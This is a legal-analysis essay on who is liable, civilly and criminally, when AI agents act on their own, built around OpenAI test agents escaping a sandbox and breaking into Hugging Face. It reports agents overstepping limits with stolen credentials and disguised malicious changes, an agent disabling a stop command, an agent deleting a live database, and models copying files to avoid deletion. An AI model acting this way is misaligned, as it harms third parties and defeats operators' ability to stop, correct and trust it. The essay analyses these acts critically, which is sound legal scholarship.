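The California Attorney General, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the attack was one of several. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorized access to databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. The complaint's introduction does not name these victims, but the descriptions appear to fit two separate incidents, one at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and another at an Australian health portal.

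Anthropic has also disclosed incidents involving Claude, and a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute prompted the investigation of Claude Mythos 5 described earlier.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The number is hard to interpret because the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control. A single forbidden web request might count as one, and so might the whole attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would clarify what was counted.

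## Whose act it is in law when the system acted on its own

The California Attorney General is suing OpenAI and could not have sued the agents. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company, can be a defendant. Mukherjee and Chang explain that courts treat an AI system as property. A claim for harm caused by property is brought against whoever is responsible for it, just as a dog's owner is sued when the dog bites someone. An agent also owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless.

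A claimant who wants to rely on what the agent did therefore needs attribution, the legal step that treats an event as the act of a particular person or company. Attribution matters more in the United States now that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts say American law may not cover rogue agents.

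### Tools, agents and employees

The simplest approach treats the system as a tool, so that its output is the act of whoever uses it. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking, the airline argued instead that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

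That was an easy case, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers. The freight company's employee had ordered the agent to stop, so it is hard to describe what the agent did next as the employee using a tool. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, still favours something close to this approach. He rejects the idea that agents "break loose" and suggests that liability falls on the developers or users who instruct them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. But he also asked whether innocent users should be responsible for results they did not foresee.

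Agency law offers another approach. An agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that software cannot agree to anything and does not face the penalties that keep human agents in line, but they think courts may still draw on the rules about authority. An agent has authority to do what the principal asked and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. If the principal allows $100 for sending a document overnight, the agent may choose the courier. An agent who spends $150 without authority owes the extra $50. An AI agent cannot pay the $50, so somebody else has to bear the loss.

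A principal can also be bound by an unauthorized act if it led an outsider to believe that the agent had authority, for example by giving the agent a job title or business card. This rule could help a supplier that accepted an order from a company's AI agent, although Anthropic told investors in 2026 that the law is unsettled on when an agent's action binds whoever deployed it. The rule does little for the clinic or Hugging Face, because neither relied on apparent authority. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent took another's "GO" message as authorization, but under agency law the message would have authorized nothing, because authority has to come from the principal.

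The analogy with an employee is more promising for a victim. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful. The employer's classic defence comes from *Joel v Morison*, an 1834 English case about a pedestrian injured by a servant's cart. The judge said that the master would not be liable if the servant had been "on a frolic of his own", that is, not on his master's business at all.

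Disobedience alone does not make an act a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver blocked a rival's bus, which his employer had expressly forbidden, and the company was still liable because he was doing its work at the time. By that standard, the freight company's agent was also doing the company's work, since it disabled the stop command to finish the job. The OpenAI agents are a harder case. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but most were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set.

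The frolic defence would work best for a model with an aim of its own. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, some models copied another model's files to save it from deletion, which served no purpose anyone had given them. If courts applied the employment rules literally, a developer's defence would get stronger the further its model strayed from the assigned task, and would be strongest if the model was scheming, which seems perverse. The defence makes sense for human employees because they have private lives that are none of the employer's business, but a model has no private life, and its stray aims are likely to come from training that the developer chose.

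English law probably avoids this problem, but only by excluding all vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached this conclusion because a company can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. In OpenAI's case, for example, an English court could ask whether the on-call team was careless when it advised in June that the ExploitGym run did not have to stop. The Taskforce also points to duties that a company cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital that fails in this duty because of an AI system is likely to be liable even if it used the system carefully.

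### California's bar on the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (originally AB 316), has been in force since January 2026. Its definition of AI is broad enough to cover both chatbots and agents, and the rule protects the clinic equally against the freight company and the developer.

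The statute lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". A defendant may also present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), so the freight company could argue that the developer was more to blame. The company presumably could not assign any blame to the model, which is not a legal person.

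When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill in June 2025, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read it as excluding all evidence about the AI system. The Senate added the list of permitted defences on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence were still allowed, according to *AB 316*, the California Legislature's analysis for the Senate floor.

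Even when this defence is barred, the plaintiff must still prove the claim. In negligence, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature, that means proving that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Suppose the clinic proves only that the agent disabled the stop command and overwrote the files. The freight company cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it does not need that defence, because the clinic has not shown that the company did anything careless. The statute also does not make the agent's act the company's act. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that it would not make cases any easier to prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with the barred defence, so the immediate effect may be small.

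A company is barred from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it can still raise other defenses, such as that no careful company could have foreseen the agent's conduct. Courts will have trouble separating the barred argument from the permitted ones because the company would use much the same logs and witnesses for each. Published tests of shutdown resistance make it harder to argue that the conduct was unforeseeable.

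The bar is also limited in scope. It covers civil defendants, according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), so a prosecutor cannot use it. Because the text refers to harm "to the plaintiff", OpenAI might argue that the bar does not apply to a suit the Attorney General brings on the public's behalf.

### The English approach to autonomous acts

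The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, published on 7 July 2026, reached a similar result through the rules on causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the statement's comparison with a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that people can misuse knives, but it is not generally liable for a stabbing because the attacker's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. A developer is similarly unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its model, unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse it should have prevented.

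The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for an AI system's autonomous act, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Their liability depends on what the system could do, how autonomous it was, and how much supervision it had or should have had. An autonomous act resembles a human decision in some ways, which might suggest that it breaks the chain of causation as a human decision can. But there is no criminal to sue instead of the developer or deployer, and it is not always clear that anyone else could be held responsible.

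Much then depends on how a court describes the "kind" of act. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet in May, so it was foreseeable that they would leave the sandbox again in July. If the court asked instead whether a break-in lasting days at another company was foreseeable, OpenAI would have a stronger argument that it was not. Either way, English and Californian law leave a defendant with much the same argument, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the system did.

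### Dividing responsibility between companies

In the Hugging Face attack, there are few parties to divide responsibility among, because OpenAI trained the models, deployed them, set their task and ran the sandbox. OpenAI could still blame outsiders, including whoever left working credentials in a public dataset, and perhaps weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security, but these arguments would at most reduce what it owed. Modal hosted the application that the agents used as a base, but nothing published so far suggests that it was careless.

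More companies are usually involved when the agent is a customer's. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had trouble with a credential while working in a test copy of the company's systems. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. Anthropic had developed the model, the company behind Cursor had deployed it in its product, PocketOS was the user, and a cloud provider hosted the data.

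In court, Anthropic would have to explain why its model used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Cursor would have to address whether its product should have asked a person before deleting anything. PocketOS would face questions about why it had left a powerful credential where the agent could find it, and the host might have to justify letting a single credential delete so much. These questions all concern human choices, so a court could answer them without deciding whose act the deletion was.

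Proving which failure caused the loss might be harder, since several had to occur before the agent could delete the database. Where several parties were careless but no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm, English courts sometimes relax the usual "but for" test and accept proof that a breach materially contributed to the damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to AI.

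Who the victim is also matters. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes a driver who chooses an autonomous car from a hospital patient who is subjected to AI without knowing it, because they have different degrees of control over the risk. PocketOS is closer to the driver. A court could reduce its damages for contributory negligence (a claimant's own carelessness), which may include failing to step in when errors first appear, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The clinic in the freight case is closer to the patient, because it had no say in the use of the agent and no means of stopping it.

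### What contracts can shift

Companies in a supply chain can agree in advance who will bear a loss, and Freshfields reports that the Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way they divide liability among themselves. A developer might promise that its stop command works, or cap what it will pay if the command fails. A customer might agree to indemnify the developer by reimbursing it for claims by others. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms of service, reads Anthropic's consumer terms as making users fully responsible for the consequences of an agent's actions, but does not say whether a court would enforce this. Anthropic warned investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents, the Free Press Journal reports.

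The clinic did not agree to these terms, so none of them binds it. If it won damages from the freight company, the contract would determine only how much the freight company could recover from the developer. An indemnity is also worth no more than the company behind it can pay. Some liabilities cannot be excluded by contract. In English law, for instance, a business cannot use a contract term to escape liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

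A contract can, however, decide whose act it is between the parties by treating anything done through a customer's account as the customer's act. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its terms with Hugging Face might matter. But the agents used other people's credentials, and a clause about OpenAI's own account might not cover that.

### Operational Agency

Under the Operational Agency framework that Mukherjee and Chang propose, a court would treat how the system pursues goals as a proxy for human intent, how it predicts consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then map how the people, companies and systems involved influenced one another, and use the map to divide culpability.

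The framework is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. The agents were persistent, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. That training is evidence of what OpenAI wanted from the model in general, but it is little evidence that OpenAI intended a break-in at Hugging Face, because the instructions named a different target. The agents' foresight is also hard to use, because the Law Commission would not count their reasoning as the knowledge of anyone at OpenAI.

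Safety design is much better evidence. People at OpenAI decided to turn off the filters and run these tests without the usual monitors, but a court hearing an ordinary negligence claim would examine those decisions anyway. The framework therefore seems to add least when a system defies its makers, because its goals are then weak evidence of theirs and could be misleading if the model is scheming. Mukherjee and Chang also intend the framework as a shield, so a developer with sound safeguards could use it in its own defence.

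### Should an AI system be a legal person?

A more radical solution would make the AI system a legal person, as the law already does with companies. Herbosch cites Alicia Lai's proposal to do this, but argues that existing tort law can handle AI agents with targeted changes. If an agent had its own money or insurance, the clinic could sue it without having to find a careless human. Legal personhood would also remove the English objection to vicarious liability, because the company would have another legal person to answer for. The Law Commission has raised the possibility of personhood for some AI systems, while Idaho and Utah have passed laws against it.

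The main objection is that the companies that profit from AI could use an AI system's legal personality to avoid paying for the harm it does. A developer could give each agent a small fund and leave victims to claim against that. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent for such a fund. A slave had no legal personality but could trade with property that the master had set aside, called the *peculium*. If the slave traded on the master's orders, the master was fully liable. For other dealings with the fund, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. Applied to AI, a similar cap would protect a company when its agent had acted against instructions. The clinic's compensation would then depend on how much the freight company had set aside.

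A legislature could avoid that result by keeping developers and deployers liable for their own carelessness, but a victim whose losses exceeded the fund would still have to prove carelessness, as victims do now. The legislature would also have to decide what counts as one person. About 1,200 agents took part in the July message board, nearly all running on the same model, and the law could treat them as 1,200 defendants or as one.

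## Offences that require knowledge or intent

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face by hand, a prosecutor could easily have identified the crime. Federal and California law both punish hacking, and the agents did most of what those laws forbid. But both laws also require a guilty state of mind. In July 2026 it was the agents that wrote that they lacked permission, and the law does not treat their reasoning as anyone's knowledge.

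### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* shows that the law protects any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which includes practically every machine on the internet and therefore Hugging Face's servers. The agents used other people's credentials and software flaws to get in, and they took private code. OpenAI could be a defendant because the law defines a "person" to include a corporation.

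The difficulty is the word "intentionally". OpenAI did intend its agents to hack something, but the target it gave them was test software that it had every right to attack. A company normally forms an intention through its people. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1909, federal courts have been able to convict a company of an employee's crime if the employee committed it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. No OpenAI employee is known to have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, and an agent is not an employee. (Someone who deliberately sends an agent to break into a computer gains nothing from this, because federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if that person had done it.)

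The Act also has three offences of causing damage, which it defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. The agents altered a private code repository at Hugging Face, which arguably counts as damage. The mildest of the three offences requires no mental element for the damage, but it does require intentional access, so liability is strict only for the consequences of a break-in that the defendant meant to commit. Even proof that OpenAI recklessly ignored the danger would not establish intentional access.

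Hugging Face could sue under the Act without waiting for a prosecutor. It would have to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring systems, and it has two years to bring the claim. But it would also need to prove a violation, including intent, just as a prosecutor would. The Act also rules out suits for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not use it to argue that OpenAI had carelessly built a model that hacks.

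The White House has asked for more prosecutions under the Act. Perez notes that Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". That wording fits OpenAI poorly because it describes a criminal who uses AI as a tool. Even if it did fit, an executive order cannot remove an element from a statute.

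### California Penal Code section 502

California's law is broader in one important way. According to the text on CounselStack, it covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" any computer. Because of the words "causes to be accessed", a prosecutor need not show that OpenAI itself broke in. The agents would not have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI had not launched them.

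It is less clear what OpenAI had to know to commit the offence. California's Penal Code says that acting "knowingly" requires knowledge of the relevant facts, but not knowledge that the act is illegal. On a broad reading, OpenAI only had to know that it was running agents that access computers and that it had no permission to enter Hugging Face's production systems. On a narrow reading, somebody at OpenAI had to know that the agents were entering an outside system, or were about to. The narrow reading seems better, because the broad one would criminalise anyone whose program accidentally enters the wrong server. FindLaw explains that a prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly did the computer-related act, and that an accident is harder to prosecute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a nonprofit's civil suit alleges that OpenAI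 did act knowingly, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The provisions differ in what the defendant must intend or know:

| Provision | Conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information | Intent to access |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code or a command that causes damage | Knowledge of sending it and intent to damage |
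| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage | Intent to access and recklessness about damage |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage and loss | Intent to access only |
| Section 502(c)(4) | Accessing a computer and, without permission, altering or deleting data | Knowledge, at least of the access |
| Section 502(c)(7) | Accessing a computer without permission, or causing this | Knowledge |
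| Section 502(c)(8) | Introducing a "computer contaminant", such as a virus | Knowledge |

The freight company may be more exposed to liability under the California statute than OpenAI is. Section 502(c)(4) applies to a person who "knowingly accesses and without permission" deletes data. The freight company knew it was accessing the rented storage, and its agent deleted the clinic's files without permission. Read literally, the statute requires nothing more. But courts usually presume that a criminal statute requires knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. The freight company's employee sent the stop command on noticing the problem, which is very strong evidence that the company did not want the files deleted.

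Under the federal Act, the dispute would be about whether the freight company had exceeded its authorized access. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this means entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to the user. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put them off limits or only a technical barrier can. That question would matter if the shared storage let the freight company's account open the clinic's folders, but the prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

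### How a company might have known

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. A team saw forbidden internet access in May, and responders investigating the 27 June alert found agents using the package server to move through OpenAI's network. A prosecutor could argue that the company therefore knew what its agents did when they got stuck. OpenAI's best reply is that knowing of a risk differs from knowing of a crime. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, treats people as knowing a future result only if they are practically certain of it. The problem staff had seen in June was inside OpenAI's own network.

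That reply would be weaker if staff had known everything that happened in May. OpenAI reports that agents found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials that month and used them to create a repository on the site, but it does not say that any employee knew this at the time. A prosecutor would want the team's messages from that week. The California Attorney General alleges 80 or more losses of control, and their value as warnings also depends on when they happened and who heard about them.

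In *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib offers an innocent explanation for the silence in May, which is that the employee who noticed the message board may have seen only one agent posting to it. But Salib thinks that even one agent breaking out would alarm anyone who did not see escapes all the time. If escapes were routine at OpenAI, the employee's calm would be easier to excuse, but the company would find it harder to claim that it trusted its sandbox.

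OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, only two days after learning of the break-in at the package server, but says it had repaired the server in between. It removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to the server software's maker. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. A company that honestly believes a danger has passed does not know that the harm will happen, even if its belief is careless. The agents then found a different flaw, so the repair may be better evidence about OpenAI's competence than about its intentions.

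The doctrine of wilful blindness applies to people who deliberately avoid finding out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said that it requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. OpenAI's monitors did not read the agents' reasoning during these tests. If they had, they might have revealed the attack while it was going on. But nobody has shown that OpenAI left them off to avoid bad news, and the company did investigate the alerts it received. A developer would be in a much worse position if it switched off its monitors after reading about the attack, or cancelled a safety test because its lawyers feared the results.

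The last possibility is to add together what different employees knew. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew, so that the bank could not avoid liability by dividing the facts among departments. On that approach, OpenAI knew by 7 July that its agents communicated with one another, had reached the internet and could seize a server. It could not rely on its statement that the leaders handling the July incident were unaware of the message board.

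Not every court lets the government prove a company's guilty knowledge by pooling what its employees knew. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to allow this against a contractor under the False Claims Act. More importantly, pooling what OpenAI's employees knew would not establish knowledge of the attack on Hugging Face, because none of them knew of it. Pooling is also a poor way to prove intent. Combining one employee's knowledge with another's decision does not show that anyone decided to break into Hugging Face.

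The legal position would be different if one person had learned of the attack while it was happening. Suppose an engineer had read the message board on 11 July and left the agents running to see how far they would get. From then on, OpenAI would have been knowingly causing access to Hugging Face's systems, and the California offence would apply fairly easily. Nothing published so far suggests this happened.

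### Obstruction and false records

A model that deceives a regulator or deletes evidence raises the same difficulty, usually more severely. Section 1519 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or other federal matter. Section 1001 punishes a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government. An honest mistake or an accidental loss of records is not enough for either offence.

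The Hugging Face agents falsified records. Wijk and colleagues describe one that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it "isolated diagnostics", apparently to make the change look harmless. Such acts fit section 1519's conduct requirement better than its intent requirement, because the agents had no federal investigation in mind. OpenAI erased the message board when it rebuilt the server in July, but it says it preserved the old server's storage, and nothing suggests it meant to obstruct anyone.

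A harder case would arise if a federal agency asked a developer for its records on shutdown failures, and the developer used a model to search the logs and draft the answer. Suppose the model leaves out its own failures and deletes the log entries that show them, and an employee who believes the draft sends it to the agency. The statement is false, but as long as no human finds out, there may be no one with the guilty mind that these offences require.

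Prior warnings would help a prosecutor less here than in a hacking case. If a developer knew from its own tests that its model sometimes falsifies records, giving the model permission to delete logs would be reckless, but recklessness is not an intent to obstruct. Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge that a record is false, for instance if a manager suspects that a draft is false and orders staff not to check it, but they do not generally accept it as a substitute for purpose. Pooling what different employees know fails for a similar reason. If an engineer knows that the logs are incomplete, and a lawyer who does not know this tells the agency that they are complete, the company has made a false statement but perhaps no one in it has lied.

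The best evidence would come from what people did after they discovered a model's deception, so a prosecutor may do better to investigate the days after the deception than the deception itself. A developer that discovered the deletion and used the same model for the next response would struggle to claim that it believed the result. An employee who found the missing entries and then told the agency that nothing was missing would commit an ordinary human offence.

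### Offences that need no intent

Legislatures can create crimes without a mental element, and they have done so mainly for goods and activities that endanger the public, such as food, medicines and pollution. Under American law, senior managers can sometimes be personally convicted of these crimes. In *United States v Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over a rodent infestation in the chain's Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated sanitation to others, but he was liable because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, whether or not he took part in it.

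The responsible corporate officer doctrine could apply to an AI agent's actions in industries the doctrine covers. If an agent running a medicine warehouse disabled a temperature alarm to keep deliveries moving, and the company shipped spoiled drugs, a prosecutor could charge the manager responsible without proving that anyone knew the alarm was off. *Park* allows a defence for a manager who was powerless to prevent the violation. A manager might argue that nobody could control the agent, but the prosecutor would answer that the manager could have declined to install it.

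The doctrine can make a manager liable only under a statute that does not require intent. It therefore does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because both hacking laws require intent or knowledge, as do the obstruction offences. American law has no general crime of letting an AI system escape.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes to fill that gap with new strict liability offences. Developers would be liable if their systems caused public harm or systemic risks, and users could be liable for risks that are common knowledge. Prosecutors would not have to reconstruct who at OpenAI had read which alert, but they could also convict a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. That is harder to justify in criminal law than in civil law, because a conviction expresses blame. If the aim is to make developers pay for harm, damages can do that without assigning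 blame.

### Treating the model's reasoning as the company's intent

A more ambitious proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, appeared online soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It argues that whoever deploys a model should be liable as if they had done what the model did. Where an offence depends on intent, a court would ask whether the model had it. The title is a little misleading, because the model's fault would still matter. OpenAI would be guilty of hacking Hugging Face if its agents had intended to do so.

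The published evidence would strongly support the charge. One agent wrote that its user had authorized only the target server, which is close to an admission that it acted "knowingly and without permission". But the charge would fail under present law because, as Krook explains, an AI system has no legal capacity to act and no mind that could be guilty. The proposal would avoid this problem by applying the rules on corporate crime and treating the model like an employee.

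Commenters on the proposal pointed out that the comparison with employees is weaker than it seems. Prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single act by one junior employee, so OpenAI might well have escaped prosecution even if a human had done the hacking. Another commenter replied that the human could have gone to prison and would have lost access to OpenAI's computers. A third compared AI with a dog, whose owner should pay for a bite victim's stitches, but said it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten someone. The difference between a fine and damages may be small for a company, but an individual who runs a model at home could face prison for what it does overnight.

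The proposal also depends on evidence about what drove the model, and a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of that. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a model used the hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Those models are old now, but the result shows that a model's written reasoning can omit something that changed its answer, so a transcript with no sign of wrongful intent would be weak evidence that there was none.

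Written reasoning deserves more weight when it incriminates the agent. If an agent writes that it lacks permission and then goes ahead, it is hard to argue that this information played no part in its processing, whatever finally caused it to act. The agents' conduct also suggested that such information affected what they did. Wijk and colleagues quote one that disguised a stolen credential because a security scanner had rejected it. Juries infer people's intentions from behaviour like that, and they could do the same for a model without deciding whether it has a mind. Written reasoning is probably better evidence that an agent recognized a limit than of why it crossed it.

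Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most had more than one motive. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they warn that the model they used for analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In a trial, the prosecution and the defence could use different models and get different accounts of the same agent's intent.

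The number of agents is another problem, because one employee's guilty mind can be enough to convict a company. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and it would be surprising if none of them ever wrote something incriminating. A court would need a rule for how many agents must share an intention, or how much influence one agent must have, before the intention counts as the company's.

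Imputing intent to a company from its model's written reasoning could also make models harder to oversee. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have reasoned so openly about cheating because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning. If one sentence of that reasoning could convict the company, developers would have a strong motive to train models not to write such sentences. The models might behave no better, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of information. Inferring intent from the model's conduct instead would avoid some of this, but it would still hold the company responsible for an intention that none of its people had.

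### Law-following AI

Imputing a model's intent deals with an offence after it has happened, whereas *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to build agents that refuse to commit it. The paper argues that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law. An agent would remain loyal to its user except where an instruction required it to break the law. The paper calls an agent that would follow such an instruction an "AI henchman".

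Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents, which need not give them rights or make them full legal persons. An agent asked to access a computer would consider whether a human in its position could lawfully do so, and refuse if not. Earlier plans for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate statutes into code. Current models can read the statutes themselves, which O'Keefe and colleagues think makes it possible to cover far more law. Since punishing an agent would achieve little, the law would have to be enforced against people. For example, a legislature could require a developer to show that an agent refuses illegal tasks before a government office may use it.

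The Hugging Face agents would not have needed much legal training. Many already recognized that the attack was out of bounds but lacked a reason to stop that outweighed finishing the task. Some evidence suggests that developers can supply one. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the attack, using the instructions and setup from its public coding product cut a model's rate of compromising out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. OpenAI ran those experiments on its own models, and good behaviour in a test may not last, but the size of the drop suggests that these systems were capable of acting lawfully.

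Such an agent could still take a cyber test, because hacking a computer with the owner's permission is legal. It would have to stop when the permitted method failed.

Some object to requiring AI agents to obey the law because statutes are vague, conflict between countries, and in some places make it a crime to criticize the government. An agent would be useless if it refused whenever a lawyer might hesitate, and would offer little protection if it judged its own conduct too generously. O'Keefe and colleagues limit the problem by concentrating on core laws and high-stakes uses, but somebody must still choose the laws and decide how certain an agent has to be before it refuses. Many acts are also crimes only if the person doing them has a particular intention, so a duty to obey those laws needs a working definition of what it means for an agent to know or intend something.

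The duty would also miss much of the behaviour that undermines oversight. An employee generally commits no crime by working on after the boss says stop, or by telling the boss that a job is finished when it isn't. Human criminal law has no equivalent of a stop command, since people cannot be switched off. The freight company's agent could have ignored the command without breaking a law that binds humans, provided it kept out of the clinic's files. A legislature that wanted agents to accept shutdown would have to add that duty expressly.

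Without it, a law-following agent might find a legal reason to resist. A model trained to put the law above its instructions might decide that deleting another model's files would destroy evidence, and then hide copies of them. Some models in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments did much the same without any legal reason. Even if the model were right about the evidence, its operators could be left unable to control it. The safer duty is to refuse openly and do nothing more, as Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did in those experiments.

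## Negligence: what care a developer owes

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to prove a duty of care, a breach, causation and a kind of harm the law compensates, but not that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack or knew about it. Negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Negligence also covers what a developer does with a model before selling it, which matters here because OpenAI never released the research model that drove the attack.

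### Duty

People whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury ordinarily owe a duty of care to anyone they might injure, including strangers. Courts can make exceptions for whole categories of cases. In *Kuciemba v Victory Woodworks* (2023), for example, the California Supreme Court held that employers have no duty to keep workers from carrying Covid-19 home to their families, partly because of the burden such a duty would place on the community.

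If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, a court would probably have little trouble finding that the developer owed the patient a duty. Hugging Face's position is weaker because its losses were financial.

### Foreseeing the act or the kind of harm

A developer can be liable in negligence even if it could not have foreseen exactly what its model would do. *Law at the Speed of AI* states that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens. The classic authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because it was foreseeable that a child might be burned by a lamp.

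The rule has limits. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The company that had chartered the ship could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but the evidence did not show that it could have foreseen the oil burning on water, so the company was not liable for the fire.

As with the "kind" of act in the English approach, much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. *Hughes* supports the broader description Hugging Face would prefer, of an agent leaving its sandbox and entering someone else's computers to finish a task. "Harm from AI" would be too broad, as "damage from oil" would have been in *The Wagon Mound*.

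OpenAI's own records also support Hugging Face. On 13 May, according to OpenAI, an agent that needed a missing file used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to search for it. This was a smaller version of what happened at the same company in July. OpenAI does not say that any employee knew of it at the time. That could be decisive in a criminal case, but negligence also covers what a careful company would have found out. A team saw forbidden internet access later that month, and a thorough investigation might have revealed that the agent had used the credential. A negligence claim would not need to show that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, as the nonprofit's suit alleges, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

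OpenAI could reply that even specialists did not foresee the attack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the outside investigators, calls the incident "absolutely wild". A kind of attack can be foreseeable even if its scale is a surprise. But the surprise may affect how much care OpenAI owed, because a company that could foresee only a small loss had less reason to spend heavily on preventing it.

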